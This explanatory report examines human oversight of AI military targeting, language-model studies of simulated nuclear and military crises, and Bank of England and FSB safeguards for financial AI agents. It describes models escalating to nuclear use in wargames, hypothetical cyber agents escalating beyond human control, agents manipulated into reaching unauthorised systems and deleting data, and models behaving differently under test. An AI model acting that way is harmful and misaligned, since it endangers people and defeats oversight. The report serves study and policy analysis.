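Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). This was probably the hearing described in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. The hearing's five listed witnesses came from human rights groups, research institutes and a university, and none represented the Defense Department. The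 commission also put Abraham's article about Lavender on the record.

The military's usual answer is that people remain in charge. CSET notes that Admiral Cooper wrote in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He added that AI could turn work that once took hours or days into seconds. Stanley said much the same when he announced Agent Network. These statements address who gives the order, but critics argue that this person may not know enough to refuse to give it.

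An AI agent can also limit a commander's decision by choosing which options to present. Suppose an agent offers a commander the choice of attacking a convoy with a drone, a jet or artillery as it passes through a village. The commander can reject all three. But if the software has discarded the option of waiting 40 minutes until the convoy reaches open country, the commander may never think of it, and the record will still show that a human chose freely among three attacks.

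The evidence on the screen can also limit human review. At Minab, even an hour with the target file might not have shown a commander that its label was wrong, because the analyst's remarks were in another system. If an image summary, a ranking and a draft target file all draw on one old database entry, they look like three pieces of evidence but amount to only one. The Patriot operators had a similar problem when a second radar seemed to confirm a missile that did not exist.

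Extra time therefore helps only if reviewers can use it to find something new, but it is still necessary because 20 seconds is too short to open a second database. Under the criteria in the human oversight table near the start, the military's answer establishes that the reviewer has authority and a means of refusal. It does not show whether the reviewer has the information, time and understanding to use them.

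This argument does not always lead to calls for more human control. An article in Small Wars Journal (2026) describes an operator who has been awake for 18 hours, is under fire and has seconds to confirm a machine's work, and warns that the approving click may "become a ritual". It proposes that the commander instead exercise judgement beforehand, by setting the area, the kinds of target, the required level of confidence and the conditions for aborting. If a click adds nothing, a military can either give the reviewer enough time and evidence or drop the click and rely on advance limits. Dropping the click makes more sense against incoming missiles than against a school that had stood in the same place for years, where waiting a day would have done little harm.

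### How AI could reduce civilian harm

People also make deadly targeting mistakes with little use of AI. In August 2021, a US strike in Afghanistan killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after US forces misidentified them. A Lawfare article cites this strike to argue that the problem at Minab was the Defense Department's practice, not the use of AI. More human control would not automatically correct that practice.

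AI could also use information that people now ignore, such as the analyst's remarks about Minab. Retired general Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his staff often left a lot of information "on the floor" because they had too few analysts. For that reason, he supports using AI to help select targets.

An automated comparison with public sources might have caught the mistake. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets but missed*, some targeting experts hope that software can compare targets with services such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for people to review. If such a check flagged 50 of 1,000 targets, the half-hour reviews in the earlier example would take 25 staff hours instead of 500. One person could finish them in about three working days.

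The check would miss the many clinics and schools that are not on public maps, and staff might again treat the absence of a warning as clearance. An enemy could also label a missile site as a school to protect it. Software should therefore be able to refer a doubtful target to a person, but a clean result should never count as verification by itself.

AI can also give planners more options for an attack. A planner with an hour might compare two weapons at one time of day, while software could compare dozens of combinations of weapon and timing. It could find that a smaller bomb at night would destroy the same equipment with fewer people nearby. However, the software will search for such an option only if its instructions give weight to civilian harm, and the commander will see the option only if the software ranks it highly enough.

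Even if AI improves accuracy, it may not reduce the total harm. If it halves a 2% error rate but lets the military carry out 300 strikes instead of 100, the number of strikes that hit the wrong place rises from two to three. Semafor makes the related point that automation increases the possible volume of strikes and could, in the worst case, produce deadly errors at scale. Officials' emphasis on 13,000 targets suggests that the US military has used at least some of the time saved to strike more. Both arguments depend on whether it has also used some of that time to check targets more carefully.

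### Records that would show the difference

Both arguments make predictions that a military could test with its own records.

| Record | If approval is nominal | If approval is real |
|---|---|---|
| Time and documents | Reviewers spend seconds on each target and open only the summary | They spend longer on doubtful targets and open the original images and reports |
| Age and origin of the evidence | Several entries lead back to one old record | Recent evidence comes from separate sources |
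| Options the software discarded | Nobody looks at them | Staff examine a sample and sometimes restore one |
| Refusals and changes | Reviewers refuse good and bad proposals at similar rates | They refuse bad ones much more often |
| Reviews without the AI's advice | Reviewers miss faults that they find when judging alone | They find at least as many faults with the advice as without it |

The argument that AI support reduces civilian harm needs further evidence. Investigators would have to compare both the total number and the rate of civilian deaths in similar strikes with and without AI support. They should also count the targets that staff removed because of an AI warning, since these are the system's clearest successes and would not appear in a list of completed strikes.

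Airwars, which investigates civilian casualties, reviewed hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm and found that they had not explored the technology behind the choice of target. CSET's *Beyond Targeting* recommends data and evaluation teams at the combatant commands, which could collect some of the missing evidence. A Senate committee has proposed requiring autonomous weapons and military AI to keep records of target selection data and logic, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Such records would show why the software recommended a target, but to judge the reviewer's approval of it, investigators would also need to know what the reviewer opened and for how long.

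As with Claude Code, a low refusal rate is hard to interpret without a known set of mistakes. Planting false targets would provide one, but doing so during live operations is too dangerous because a reviewer might approve one. A safer test would replay old target files in an exercise, including the file for the school at Minab under another name, and count how many reviewers check more than the label.

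## Language models in simulated military crises

In a military crisis, a rival state responds to each move, and its software may respond before anyone on either side knows that something has happened. Two automated systems could therefore escalate a conflict that neither government intended.

### How two defensive agents could escalate

In a 2025 essay for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva describe one way AI agents could cause escalation. In their scenario, two states use AI agents for cyberattack and cyber defence. The attacking agent learns that more aggressive attacks get it into more networks. The defending agent learns that active defence, which can mean going after the attacker's own computers, works better than waiting. Without human oversight and rules for managing escalation, the two agents could drive each other into attacks with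 real-world consequences.

The same thing could happen to states A and B even if both tell their agents only to defend. The hypothetical exchange below starts with spyware that criminals planted in A using servers they rent in B.

| Time | Action | How it looks to the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A's agent finds the spyware at a power company and scans the servers in B that control it | A is looking for weak points before an attack |
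| 20 seconds | B's agent installs a monitoring program in A's network to get early warning | B now has the access it would need to cut off A's power |
| 45 seconds | A's agent disables the servers that run the monitoring program | A's attack has begun, because these servers also carry data from B's missile-warning satellites |
| 70 seconds | B's agent shuts down the power company's control system | B has attacked civilians |
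| 5 minutes | Duty officers in both states read their first alerts | Both logs correctly show an attack by the other state |

Neither agent malfunctions, but each defensive move looks hostile because watching a network and sabotaging it require the same access. In another SIPRI paper, Chernavskikh and Palayer call escalation inadvertent when a state doesn't expect its action to cause it, probably because the action crosses a rival's threshold. They warn that a cyberattack on a space system that supports both conventional and nuclear weapons could make the target respond as if its nuclear deterrent were under attack. The satellite data in the example creates that danger, and A's agent has no information that the data is there.

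B's agent also gains by acting first. Suppose a surprise attack would do 100 units of damage to B, and striking first would prevent it but bring retaliation that does 20. Waiting then has an expected loss of 100 times the probability that A will attack, so striking first looks better once that probability exceeds 20%. B's agent might have estimated it at 5% before the scan and 30% after losing the servers. A faces the same calculation, and if each side knows this, each has a further reason to expect an early strike. Backup systems that reduced the damage from a surprise attack to 40 would raise the threshold to 50%, making a misunderstanding less likely to lead either side to strike first.

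The officers learn of the exchange almost four minutes after it is over. If B's agent had needed approval to enter A's network, someone might have phoned A to ask about the scan. But a state that expects an attack within seconds will be reluctant to require approval that takes minutes.

### Flash wars

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger and now a director at the Center for a New American Security, compares this danger to a stock market flash crash. In an article excerpted on the centre's website (CNAS (2018)), he wrote that markets have circuit breakers but battlefields have no such fail-safe. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he asked whether a "flash war" could escalate too fast for people to control.

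A stock exchange can pause trading for everyone at once, so no trader loses by obeying. States have no such referee, and one that switches off its own cyber agent is still exposed to the other side's. Each government might want both agents to stop but still refuse to go first. A hotline between them helps only after someone has noticed the clash between the agents.

A war is also less likely than a market to correct itself. Cheap shares attract buyers, which helped prices recover in 2010. A blackout gives its victims no similar reason to make peace. However, most military action is much slower than trading. Ships and troops take hours or days to move, which gives leaders time to intervene, so the comparison with markets fits cyber operations and missile defence better than a ground war. Military agents would also rarely interact with their opponents before a crisis, whereas trading programs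 interact every day and leave records that investigators can study. Without such records, researchers have mostly used simulations.

### Eight simulated nations

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known early test. In each game, one language model played eight nations with goals and histories loosely based on real countries. On each of 14 simulated days, every nation could send messages and take up to three of 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. Another model described the consequences. Each game began with a cyberattack, an invasion or no triggering event. Rivera and colleagues tested five models, with ten games for each model and starting point, 150 in all.

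Each action received a score, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation. Every model escalated at the start and built up its military, and none showed statistically significant de-escalation over the game. In the version without a triggering event, GPT-3.5's average score rose from 10 to 26. Only 0.21% of its actions in that version were nuclear, but with eight nations acting for two weeks, that averaged 1.2 per game. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 took no nuclear actions in any version.

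In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran the version without a trigger using a small model from Mistral. Adding fewer than 50 words that asked it to think about de-escalation reduced the average score by 57%, and nearly eliminating randomness from its answers reduced it by 48%. They concluded that calls to restrict such models in national security were premature. However, the game still escalated somewhat under every treatment, and a similarly short prompt may also be able to increase escalation.

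### Models and human experts in the same crisis

Rivera and colleagues used no human players. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave a two-move wargame to both 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The researchers ran 80 simulated games for each configuration of each model. Players advised the US president during a confrontation with Chinese vessels near Taiwan. By the second move, an AI-enabled US weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties.

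Of 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 matched the experts' frequency on 16, GPT-4 on ten and GPT-4o on nine. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use the AI weapon for automated targeting. These results from Lamparth and colleagues are mixed, though Payne, whose own study appears below, says they found the models significantly more aggressive than people.

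The experts were often aggressive too. Teams that were aggressive in the first move were aggressive again in the second 94% of the time, and 65% of teams that started with de-escalation became aggressive in the second. The figures for GPT-4o were 100% and 86%.

The players differed more clearly in how they argued. Each model wrote a discussion among six imaginary advisers, who rarely disagreed. It made no significant difference whether the instructions described all the advisers as strict pacifists or aggressive sociopaths. A government that used such a model to predict an unusual opponent's actions could therefore get the same answer for very different leaders.

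### Nuclear crises with and without a deadline

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London (2026) tested newer models over much longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne numbered them for analysis, with nuclear signalling starting at 125, tactical nuclear use at 450, threats of strategic nuclear strikes at 850 and all-out nuclear war at 1,000. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the numbers.

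Press coverage focused on a 95% figure. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported that models used tactical nuclear weapons in nearly all the games, while King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* described the 95% as threats. Payne gives the same percentage for both mutual nuclear signalling and tactical use, but he seems to count any action at 450 or above as tactical use, including a strategic threat at 850. In one game, Claude described such a threat as "staying below actual nuclear use". The share of games in which a model fired a nuclear weapon may therefore be lower than 95%.

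All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the other two cases came from a rule that occasionally replaced a player's action with a more escalatory one, without telling the opponent that it was an accident. In those two cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen levels 950 and 725, and the rule raised both to 1,000. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questions the design and interpretation of this rule. Accidents happen in real crises, but here they could only escalate the conflict. They also occurred in 86% of games, so the frequency of all-out war partly reflects Payne's settings.

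GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a time limit than in open-ended ones. Its median peak escalation level was 900 with a time limit and 175 without, and its win rate was 75% with a time limit and 0% without. Claude reached about 850 in both types of game. A government that tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would have thought it cautious. Payne acknowledges that the games with time limits also used different scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effects of the two.

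No model made a concession, although eight of the available actions were concessions. Payne suggests that during training, models may learn to escalate more easily than to give in, or that they may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler possible explanation is that, under the rules, every game ended with a winner and a loser. Threats were a poor way to win peacefully, since opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions.

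### One model under three sets of rules

Two later studies also tested GPT-5.2, with almost opposite results. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked nine models to make one decision at the end of a fictional contest. The models advised the only side with nuclear weapons. Its leaders expected them to win, and the enemy couldn't retaliate. GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear strike in 93% to 100% of runs, depending on the side's position and the language of the instructions.

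In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios written by international relations experts. Of these scenarios, 76 were about escalation. The models gave about 380,000 answers in all. Every model, including GPT-5.2, recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers about escalation.

The difference comes mainly from the tasks. Touchent's task made launching the winning move and left out casualties, so a person who treated it as a board game would probably launch too. Jensen and colleagues' scenarios involved real states and gave no instruction to win. Neither percentage is a general measure of how likely GPT-5.2 is to start a nuclear war.

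Under Touchent's rules, some models still did not always launch. With English instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched when its side was level or ahead, but launched in 90% of runs when it would otherwise lose. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs when it was already winning, and never when the same instructions were in Japanese. In a further test, requiring Sonnet to write out its analysis in English raised its launch rate under English instructions from 40% to 93%. When the instructions were in English but the analysis had to be in Japanese, the rate was 37%.

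Jensen and colleagues found that the models recommended threats more often than strikes. Nuclear threats made up 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model. The answers were also unstable. The researchers asked each question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of escalation questions. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

In the first two rounds of another crisis game, published in War on the Rocks after Payne's study, the models showed restraint and found ways out of the crisis, even after the designers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. In the third round, the designers told that side to settle a long-standing dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons.

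### What the studies varied

| Factor | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Available moves | The War on the Rocks game added tactical nuclear weapons | The models still avoided escalation |
| | Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions | Models chose it in 19% of answers about escalation |
| Deadlines | Payne compared scenarios with and without one | GPT-5.2 escalated much further with one |
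| Wording of goals and roles | The War on the Rocks game told one side to settle the dispute on its terms | Nuclear use followed |
| | Jensen and colleagues changed the state that the model advised | Nuclear threats or use made up 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States |
| Penalty for losing | Touchent varied whether the side would lose without launching | Claude Opus 4.6 launched mainly when it would |
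| Training | Rivera and colleagues included a version of GPT-4 without safety training | Nuclear actions made up about 7% of its moves, against none for ordinary GPT-4 |

The evidence is strongest that the wording of a prompt affects what models do, because several studies changed only a few sentences. Lamparth and colleagues added the president's three priorities to the briefing: protect US personnel, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalating, in that order. GPT-3.5 then fired on Chinese vessels more often, despite the instruction to avoid escalating, perhaps because that priority came last.

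Payne's scenarios also described the leaders. They called one side's leader unpredictable, and Gemini described its unpredictability as a deliberate tool. A model's apparent personality may therefore partly result from the role it was assigned.

The effect of training is harder to isolate. The closest test compares two versions of GPT-4, but the untrained version also lacked practice in following instructions and saw less of the game's history because it could process less text. Payne attributes GPT-5.2's restraint in open-ended games to training on human feedback, but says that outsiders cannot prove this. In an essay that War on the Rocks quotes, Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie blame escalation on training text heavily skewed towards coercion. No study covered here tested that explanation by training otherwise identical models on different texts.

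### From simulated leaders to real advisers

No state is known to have given a language model authority to launch nuclear weapons, and most nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to delegate the launch decision, but that AI could still make people more likely to go to war through arms races, miscalculation and machine speed. The simulations are therefore a poor basis for predicting that an AI will launch a missile. A second article in War on the Rocks notes that Payne's study is more carefully qualified than most of the headlines about it.

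The games also leave out most of a government. In Payne's version, one model plays the president, cabinet, diplomats and generals. A real order to attack passes through people who can question it, and allies may refuse to help. These checks don't always prevent war, but they create more chances to stop a bad decision. Simulated leaders also face no real consequences if a city is destroyed. Neither did the experts in Lamparth and colleagues' wargame, so their choices are a fairer comparison for the models' choices than the decisions of real leaders in past crises.

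Models can still influence a crisis as advisers. Axios reported that xAI had agreed to let the US military use its model Grok in classified systems. Chernavskikh and Palayer warn that opaque recommendations can bias a leader towards acting, and that faster analysis may leave less time to decide. A human would still make the final choice, as with targeting software, but the model's list of options might include two nuclear threats and no concession.

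Staff could reduce this risk by asking a model the same question several times and checking whether its answers disagree. Repetition would not reveal options that the model never suggests, such as the concessions in Payne's games, so someone would have to add those by hand. How much any of this changes leaders' decisions is unknown, and Jensen and colleagues list the effect of models' tendencies on human decisions as a subject for future research.

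The simulations are even less informative about the two cyber agents. In all these studies, a model makes decisions in turns or answers a single question, and no human supervisor has to notice an exchange and stop it in time. The results help show whether a model will choose to escalate, but they don't test whether two agents could escalate faster than people can react. The best evidence on this second question still comes from financial markets.

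## Safeguards proposed by financial regulators

Financial regulators can order all the banks and funds in a country to change their systems or stop trading, whereas rival states answer to no such regulator. In 2026 the Bank of England discussed several ways to use these powers on AI agents, though most are still only ideas.

### The Bank of England's position in 2026

Early in the year, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the Bank for taking a "wait and see" approach to AI in financial services. The committee called for AI-specific stress tests. It also wanted the Treasury, the UK's finance ministry, to place the major AI and cloud providers under financial regulators' oversight by the end of 2026.

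Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the criticism on 1 April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026). She listed the Bank's work, including 2023 principles on managing the risks of banks' models, surveys, meetings with firms and research with other central banks. She wrote that firms did not seem to have adopted agentic AI in ways that would present systemic risk, but that the risk would probably grow, perhaps quickly. The Bank had been active, but almost everything she listed was monitoring, research or general guidance, and none of it was a new rule for AI agents.

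By 30 June Breeden was less confident that existing rules would be enough. In *Agents of change* (2026), a speech at a central bankers' conference in Sintra, Portugal, she said the length of software task that the latest models could complete had once doubled about every seven months, but by 2024 was doubling about every four. The Bank and the FCA survey firms' use of AI every two years, so at the faster rate task length would grow 64-fold between surveys. Adoption is slower, but a regulator who relied mainly on the survey could still miss a rapid change.

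On 26 November, the Financial Policy Committee said in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both individual agents and groups of them. It also warned that firms were becoming more closely connected by using the same technologies and providers. But the committee still judged that firms made only limited use of agents in systemically important functions, according to Business Quarter, and it wanted safeguards to develop as firms gave agents more authority. The Bank had become more concerned about controlling agents since April, though its view of how much firms were using them had hardly changed.

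### Why a person cannot approve every action

In her June speech, Breeden said it was "unlikely to be realistic" to rely on a human in the loop for everything agents do. She expected finance to become more autonomous, larger in scale and faster, and noted that regulators had not written existing rules with autonomous agents in mind. Companies were also trying to automate the last step of a purchase, so that a customer could ask an agent to refill the fridge. If the customer had to approve 30 groceries separately, using the agent would save little effort.

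The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February record outside experts noting that keeping a human in the loop could become harder as firms adopt agents. *BoE told 'human-in-the-loop' model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported that firms had told the Bank that traditional methods of validating models were also under strain. Firms would save money if regulators required fewer approvals, so their view deserves somewhat less weight. However, the experiment in which professional testers approved most of a coding agent's dangerous commands supports the concern about human oversight.

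The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, called in October for more intensive human oversight of higher-risk uses. It said firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). A bank could follow both Breeden and the FSB by letting an agent pay a regular supplier without approval but requiring approval for any new account number.

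### Six safeguards

Breeden raised several of the safeguards below as questions and left their design open. Where she gave no details, the table describes the most likely arrangement.

| Safeguard | Trigger | Who acts | Failure it addresses | How it could do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits within firms | An action above a set size or level of risk | The firm's staff and systems | One agent's mistake or manipulation | Requests for approval pile up in a crisis |
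| Simulations and stress tests | A regulator's decision to run one | Regulators and firms together | Herding that tests of single agents miss | A pass gives false reassurance |
| Public-policy aims in agents' objectives | None, since they apply all the time | Firms, perhaps to a regulator's standard | Agents that gain from instability | Agents with the same aim act alike |
| Market-wide circuit breaker or kill switch | Extreme price moves, or signs of faulty agents | An exchange or regulator | A crash that spreads faster than firms can respond | It stops buyers as well as sellers |
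| Back-up between banks | The failure of one bank's systems | Another bank | A cyberattack or outage | The attack or the losses spread to the second bank |
| Oversight of critical suppliers | The Treasury's designation of a supplier | Regulators and the supplier | An outage that hits many firms at once | Firms treat designation as a seal of approval |

### Limits within firms

The limits firms set on their own agents are the easiest safeguard to introduce, because each firm controls its own systems. The FSB's guidance describes a large life insurer that tested its agents and found that people could manipulate them into trying to enter unauthorised systems. One agent tried to delete data files, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). Narrow permissions would block both actions even if nobody noticed the manipulation.

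Approval triggers are less dependable in a crisis. Suppose a firm requires human approval for any trade above £1 million, and for every trade once the market has fallen 3% in a day. Its agents normally make ten requests an hour, and a reviewer who spends three minutes on each can handle 20. On the day of a crash, 200 requests arrive in the first hour, which would take the reviewer ten hours. The firm must then delay trades that may be urgent or have the reviewer approve them without reading them.

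The firm could train other staff to help on such days, or let agents make small, risk-reducing trades without approval. But a sale that reduces one fund's risk also lowers the price for everyone else, and if every fund makes the same exception, their agents will all be selling without supervision during a crash.

### Simulations and stress tests

A conventional stress test checks whether each bank would survive the same bad news. To find herding, a regulator needs several rounds, so that firms can respond to what the others did. In the earlier bond example, each of the five funds would have reported a single small sale after bad news lowered the price by 2%. A regulator who added up the sales would have found that they increased the total fall to 4.5%. A second round, in which the regulator asked all five funds what they would do next, would have revealed the danger.

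The Bank already runs exercises of this kind with people. It is also studying herding among AI agents in Project Logos, the simulated market described earlier. In April, Breeden told the Treasury Committee that she agreed that stress tests are valuable and that the Bank would include AI scenarios in its wider testing, but she did not commit to a dedicated AI test.

In October the Bank of England was still considering AI as one option for its next system-wide exercise, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI’s Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). The current exercise, which concerns private markets and ends in 2027, includes a fall in the value of AI companies. That tests whether investors can bear losses on AI shares, not how trading agents would behave.

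Agents are in one way easier to test than people, because a firm can run an agent through the same crisis a hundred times. But rare behaviour is still easy to miss. If an agent makes a dangerous trade in 1% of runs, the chance of seeing none in 100 runs is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Breeden also mentioned evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real use.

Firms could make test results less useful by adjusting their agents to the scenario. If the regulator always tests a fall in government bond prices, an agent may learn to handle only that. Firms that all adjust to the same test may also end up with more similar agents. A regulator can reduce both problems by varying the scenarios and keeping some secret.

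### Public-policy aims in agents' objectives

Breeden also asked whether firms could build public-policy aims into what agents try to achieve. This would address the danger that an agent trained only for profit might learn to gain from market stress. In its simplest form, the agent would maximise

profit − k × cost to others,

where k sets how much weight it gives to harm outside the firm. Suppose an agent must sell some bonds today. Selling them all at once earns £100,000 more than selling gradually, but lowers prices enough to cost other investors £150,000. The agent will sell gradually only if 150,000k is greater than 100,000, which means k must be above about 0.67.

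A firm that alone chose such a value would lose £100,000 on this trade, while its rivals could still sell quickly. Regulators would therefore probably have to impose the aim on every firm. They would also need to measure the cost to others, which is difficult because nobody observes what the price would have been without the agent's order. An agent could learn to reduce the measured cost without reducing the real one, for instance by selling in a market that the measure doesn't cover.

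An instruction to avoid destabilising the market could do harm even if every agent followed it. If all the agents refrain from selling when prices fall, their firms may hold loss-making investments for too long, and might then reach their loss limits together and sell at the same moment. A firm may also give a language-model agent this instruction with no numerical objective, in which case two copies of the same model might interpret it differently.

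### Kill switches and a false alarm

Exchanges can already pause trading in one share or in the whole market. Breeden asked whether regulators need a similar mechanism for AI that could limit or stop trading across the market if faulty models cause a meltdown. She did not say who would operate it, or whether it would stop every trader or only the AI agents.

A switch that stopped only AI agents would leave people free to trade, but it would also remove every agent that was buying. Suppose a share trades at £100, and buyers have placed orders for 10,000 shares at £99.90, another 10,000 at £99.80, and so on down. AI agents placed the orders for 8,000 of the 10,000 shares at each price. A pension fund starts to sell 40,000 shares, only because it needs cash.

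After the fund sells its first 10,000 shares, a monitoring system wrongly flags the agents absorbing the sale as herding, because dozens of them bought in the same second. It switches all the agents off, which cancels their remaining orders. With buyers for only 2,000 shares left at each price, the fund's other 30,000 shares push the price down another 15 steps. When the price falls to £98.50 along the way, it triggers stop-loss orders to sell 6,000 more shares.

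| | Agents stay on | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Shares sold | 40,000 | 46,000 |
| Shares wanted at each price after the first | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Final price | £99.60 | £98.10 |
| Fall | 40p | £1.90 |

The false alarm makes the price fall almost five times as large, which then seems to confirm the alarm. An official might conclude that the agents had done even more damage than feared and keep them switched off. Some agents would also have unfinished trades. An agent that had bought shares but not yet sold a matching futures contract would leave its firm exposed to the falling price.

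False alarms would probably outnumber real ones, because crashes are rare. If agents caused an emergency on one trading day in 500, a detector that caught 95% of emergencies and wrongly fired on 1% of other days would produce about five false alarms for each emergency it caught. That might be acceptable if false alarms did little harm, but in a market where agents do most of the buying, a false alarm could cause the crash that the switch was meant to prevent.

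A narrower switch would do less harm. It could stop agents from placing new sell orders but leave their existing buy orders in place. In the example, the price would still have fallen by only 40p. Firms would object if their agents could not withdraw those orders when genuinely bad news arrived, because they would have to buy at outdated prices. Pausing the whole market treats everyone equally and does not require identifying agents, but it also stops people with good reasons to trade.

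A kill switch would also be an attractive target, because anyone who could trigger it could first bet on a fall in prices. A regulator would therefore need to secure the switch at least as carefully as the agents it controls, perhaps by requiring two officials to act together, though this would slow the response.

### Back-up between banks

Kill switches are for agents that trade too much, but regulators also worry that firms' systems will stop working altogether. In *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026), dated 28 August, Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB) and governor of the Bank of England, warned of the risks from the most advanced AI models and of a possible disorderly fall in markets. Muncaster (2026) reported in *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* that the letter's passages on AI concentrated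 on cyberattacks and urged firms and authorities to prepare for disruption at several firms at once, or at a technology supplier they share.

Breeden had suggested in June that one bank might take over another's basic functions during such a disruption. She cited Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme, launched in 2022, as a precedent. She compared the idea with deposit insurance, which protects customers when a bank runs out of money but not when its computers fail.

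Suppose an attack shuts down a bank with 10 million customers, and a second bank agrees to pay each of them up to £100 a day. The second bank could have to pay out £1 billion a day before it knows whether the first bank's records are correct. Some customers may already have spent the money shown in the last available record. The two banks would need to agree beforehand who bears the resulting losses, and the second would need enough cash and staff to serve both sets of customers.

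The connection between the banks could also let an attacker move from one to the other. And if both depend on the same cloud company, an outage there would disable the back-up too. Breeden's alternatives partly avoid this problem. Important firms could keep completely separate reserve systems, or be able to rebuild their main systems quickly from "bare metal" (machines with nothing installed). Bailey's letter also emphasised rebuilding. However, separate systems are expensive, and a rebuilt system is safe only if the firm has a clean copy of its data and has removed the original weakness.

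### Oversight of critical suppliers

Because so many firms use the same few suppliers, regulators also want some direct authority over the suppliers. UK regulators published rules for "critical third parties" in November 2024. The Treasury decides which suppliers the rules cover, and regulators then oversee those suppliers' ability to withstand and recover from disruption. The Treasury had not designated any supplier by April 2026, when officials were still gathering evidence. The Treasury Committee said it was unclear why the process had been so slow.

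Designating a supplier would give regulators information that a single bank often cannot get, such as how many other banks depend on the same data centre. According to Reed and colleagues, the supplier's duties would mainly concern governance, similar to those of regulated firms. However, banks might treat a designated supplier as officially approved and move even more of their business to it. Compliance costs could also discourage smaller competitors that would have reduced the system's dependence on the largest companies.

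Regulators' advice on security could create a similar problem. Breeden wants firms to install software fixes quickly, because attackers can study a published fix to work out the weakness it repairs. But a faulty fix can itself cause an outage, as an update from the security company CrowdStrike did in 2024. If every bank installs a faulty fix within an hour, their systems may all fail at about the same time. Suppliers could release fixes to a tenth of banks first, although the rest would remain exposed for longer. The right delay would depend on how quickly attackers could exploit the weakness, and AI is shortening that time.

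A shared supplier's model could cause herding even if it never went offline, by leading agents at 50 firms to sell the same asset. Oversight of suppliers therefore needs to be combined with tests of how agents behave. The UK rules focus on outages and do not provide such tests by themselves.

### The Financial Stability Board's 12 practices

The FSB published its final guidance, a set of 12 practices for adopting AI, on 15 October 2026. Four concern the whole organisation: board oversight, accountability, risk management and the ability to adapt as AI changes. The other eight concern each use of AI: risk assessment, choice of technology, data, explainability, performance, human oversight, cybersecurity and outside suppliers.

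In its June draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), the Financial Stability Board (FSB) called its practices a "menu" and said that firms must still meet local legal requirements. DIGIT reports that the practices are voluntary and are not a binding international standard. A small firm with a low-risk chatbot can do much less than a large bank that uses AI in a critical function. In *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), a commentary on the draft, the law firm Skadden predicted that the practices would probably influence supervisors anyway. That seems right, since few banks will want to have no answer if a supervisor asks why they have not followed published good practice.

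The FSB strengthened its recommendations on agents after the consultation. It dropped a suggestion that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees", and said instead that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. The change is sensible because six months of good work justifies more trust in a new employee than in an agent. Reed and colleagues add that an agent built by another company may accept risks that the bank using it would refuse, and that the difference is hard to detect.

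GFMA (2026), which represents large financial firms, asked the FSB to keep its guidance technology-neutral and not to turn its case studies into prescriptive requirements. The FSB largely complied. Its 12 practices leave each firm to decide what counts as high risk, and most apply within a single firm. A fund could follow all of them without learning how its agents would interact with its rivals' agents.

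### Binding duties in the UK and the EU

The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime already makes named people responsible for much of what happens inside a financial firm, and regulators can penalise senior managers personally for breaking its conduct rules. If an AI agent pays a forged invoice, the manager responsible for payments may have to show what precautions the bank took. Reed and colleagues think the FCA is unlikely to accept an AI system's autonomy as an excuse, although the Mills Review left the matter to future reform of the law on liability.

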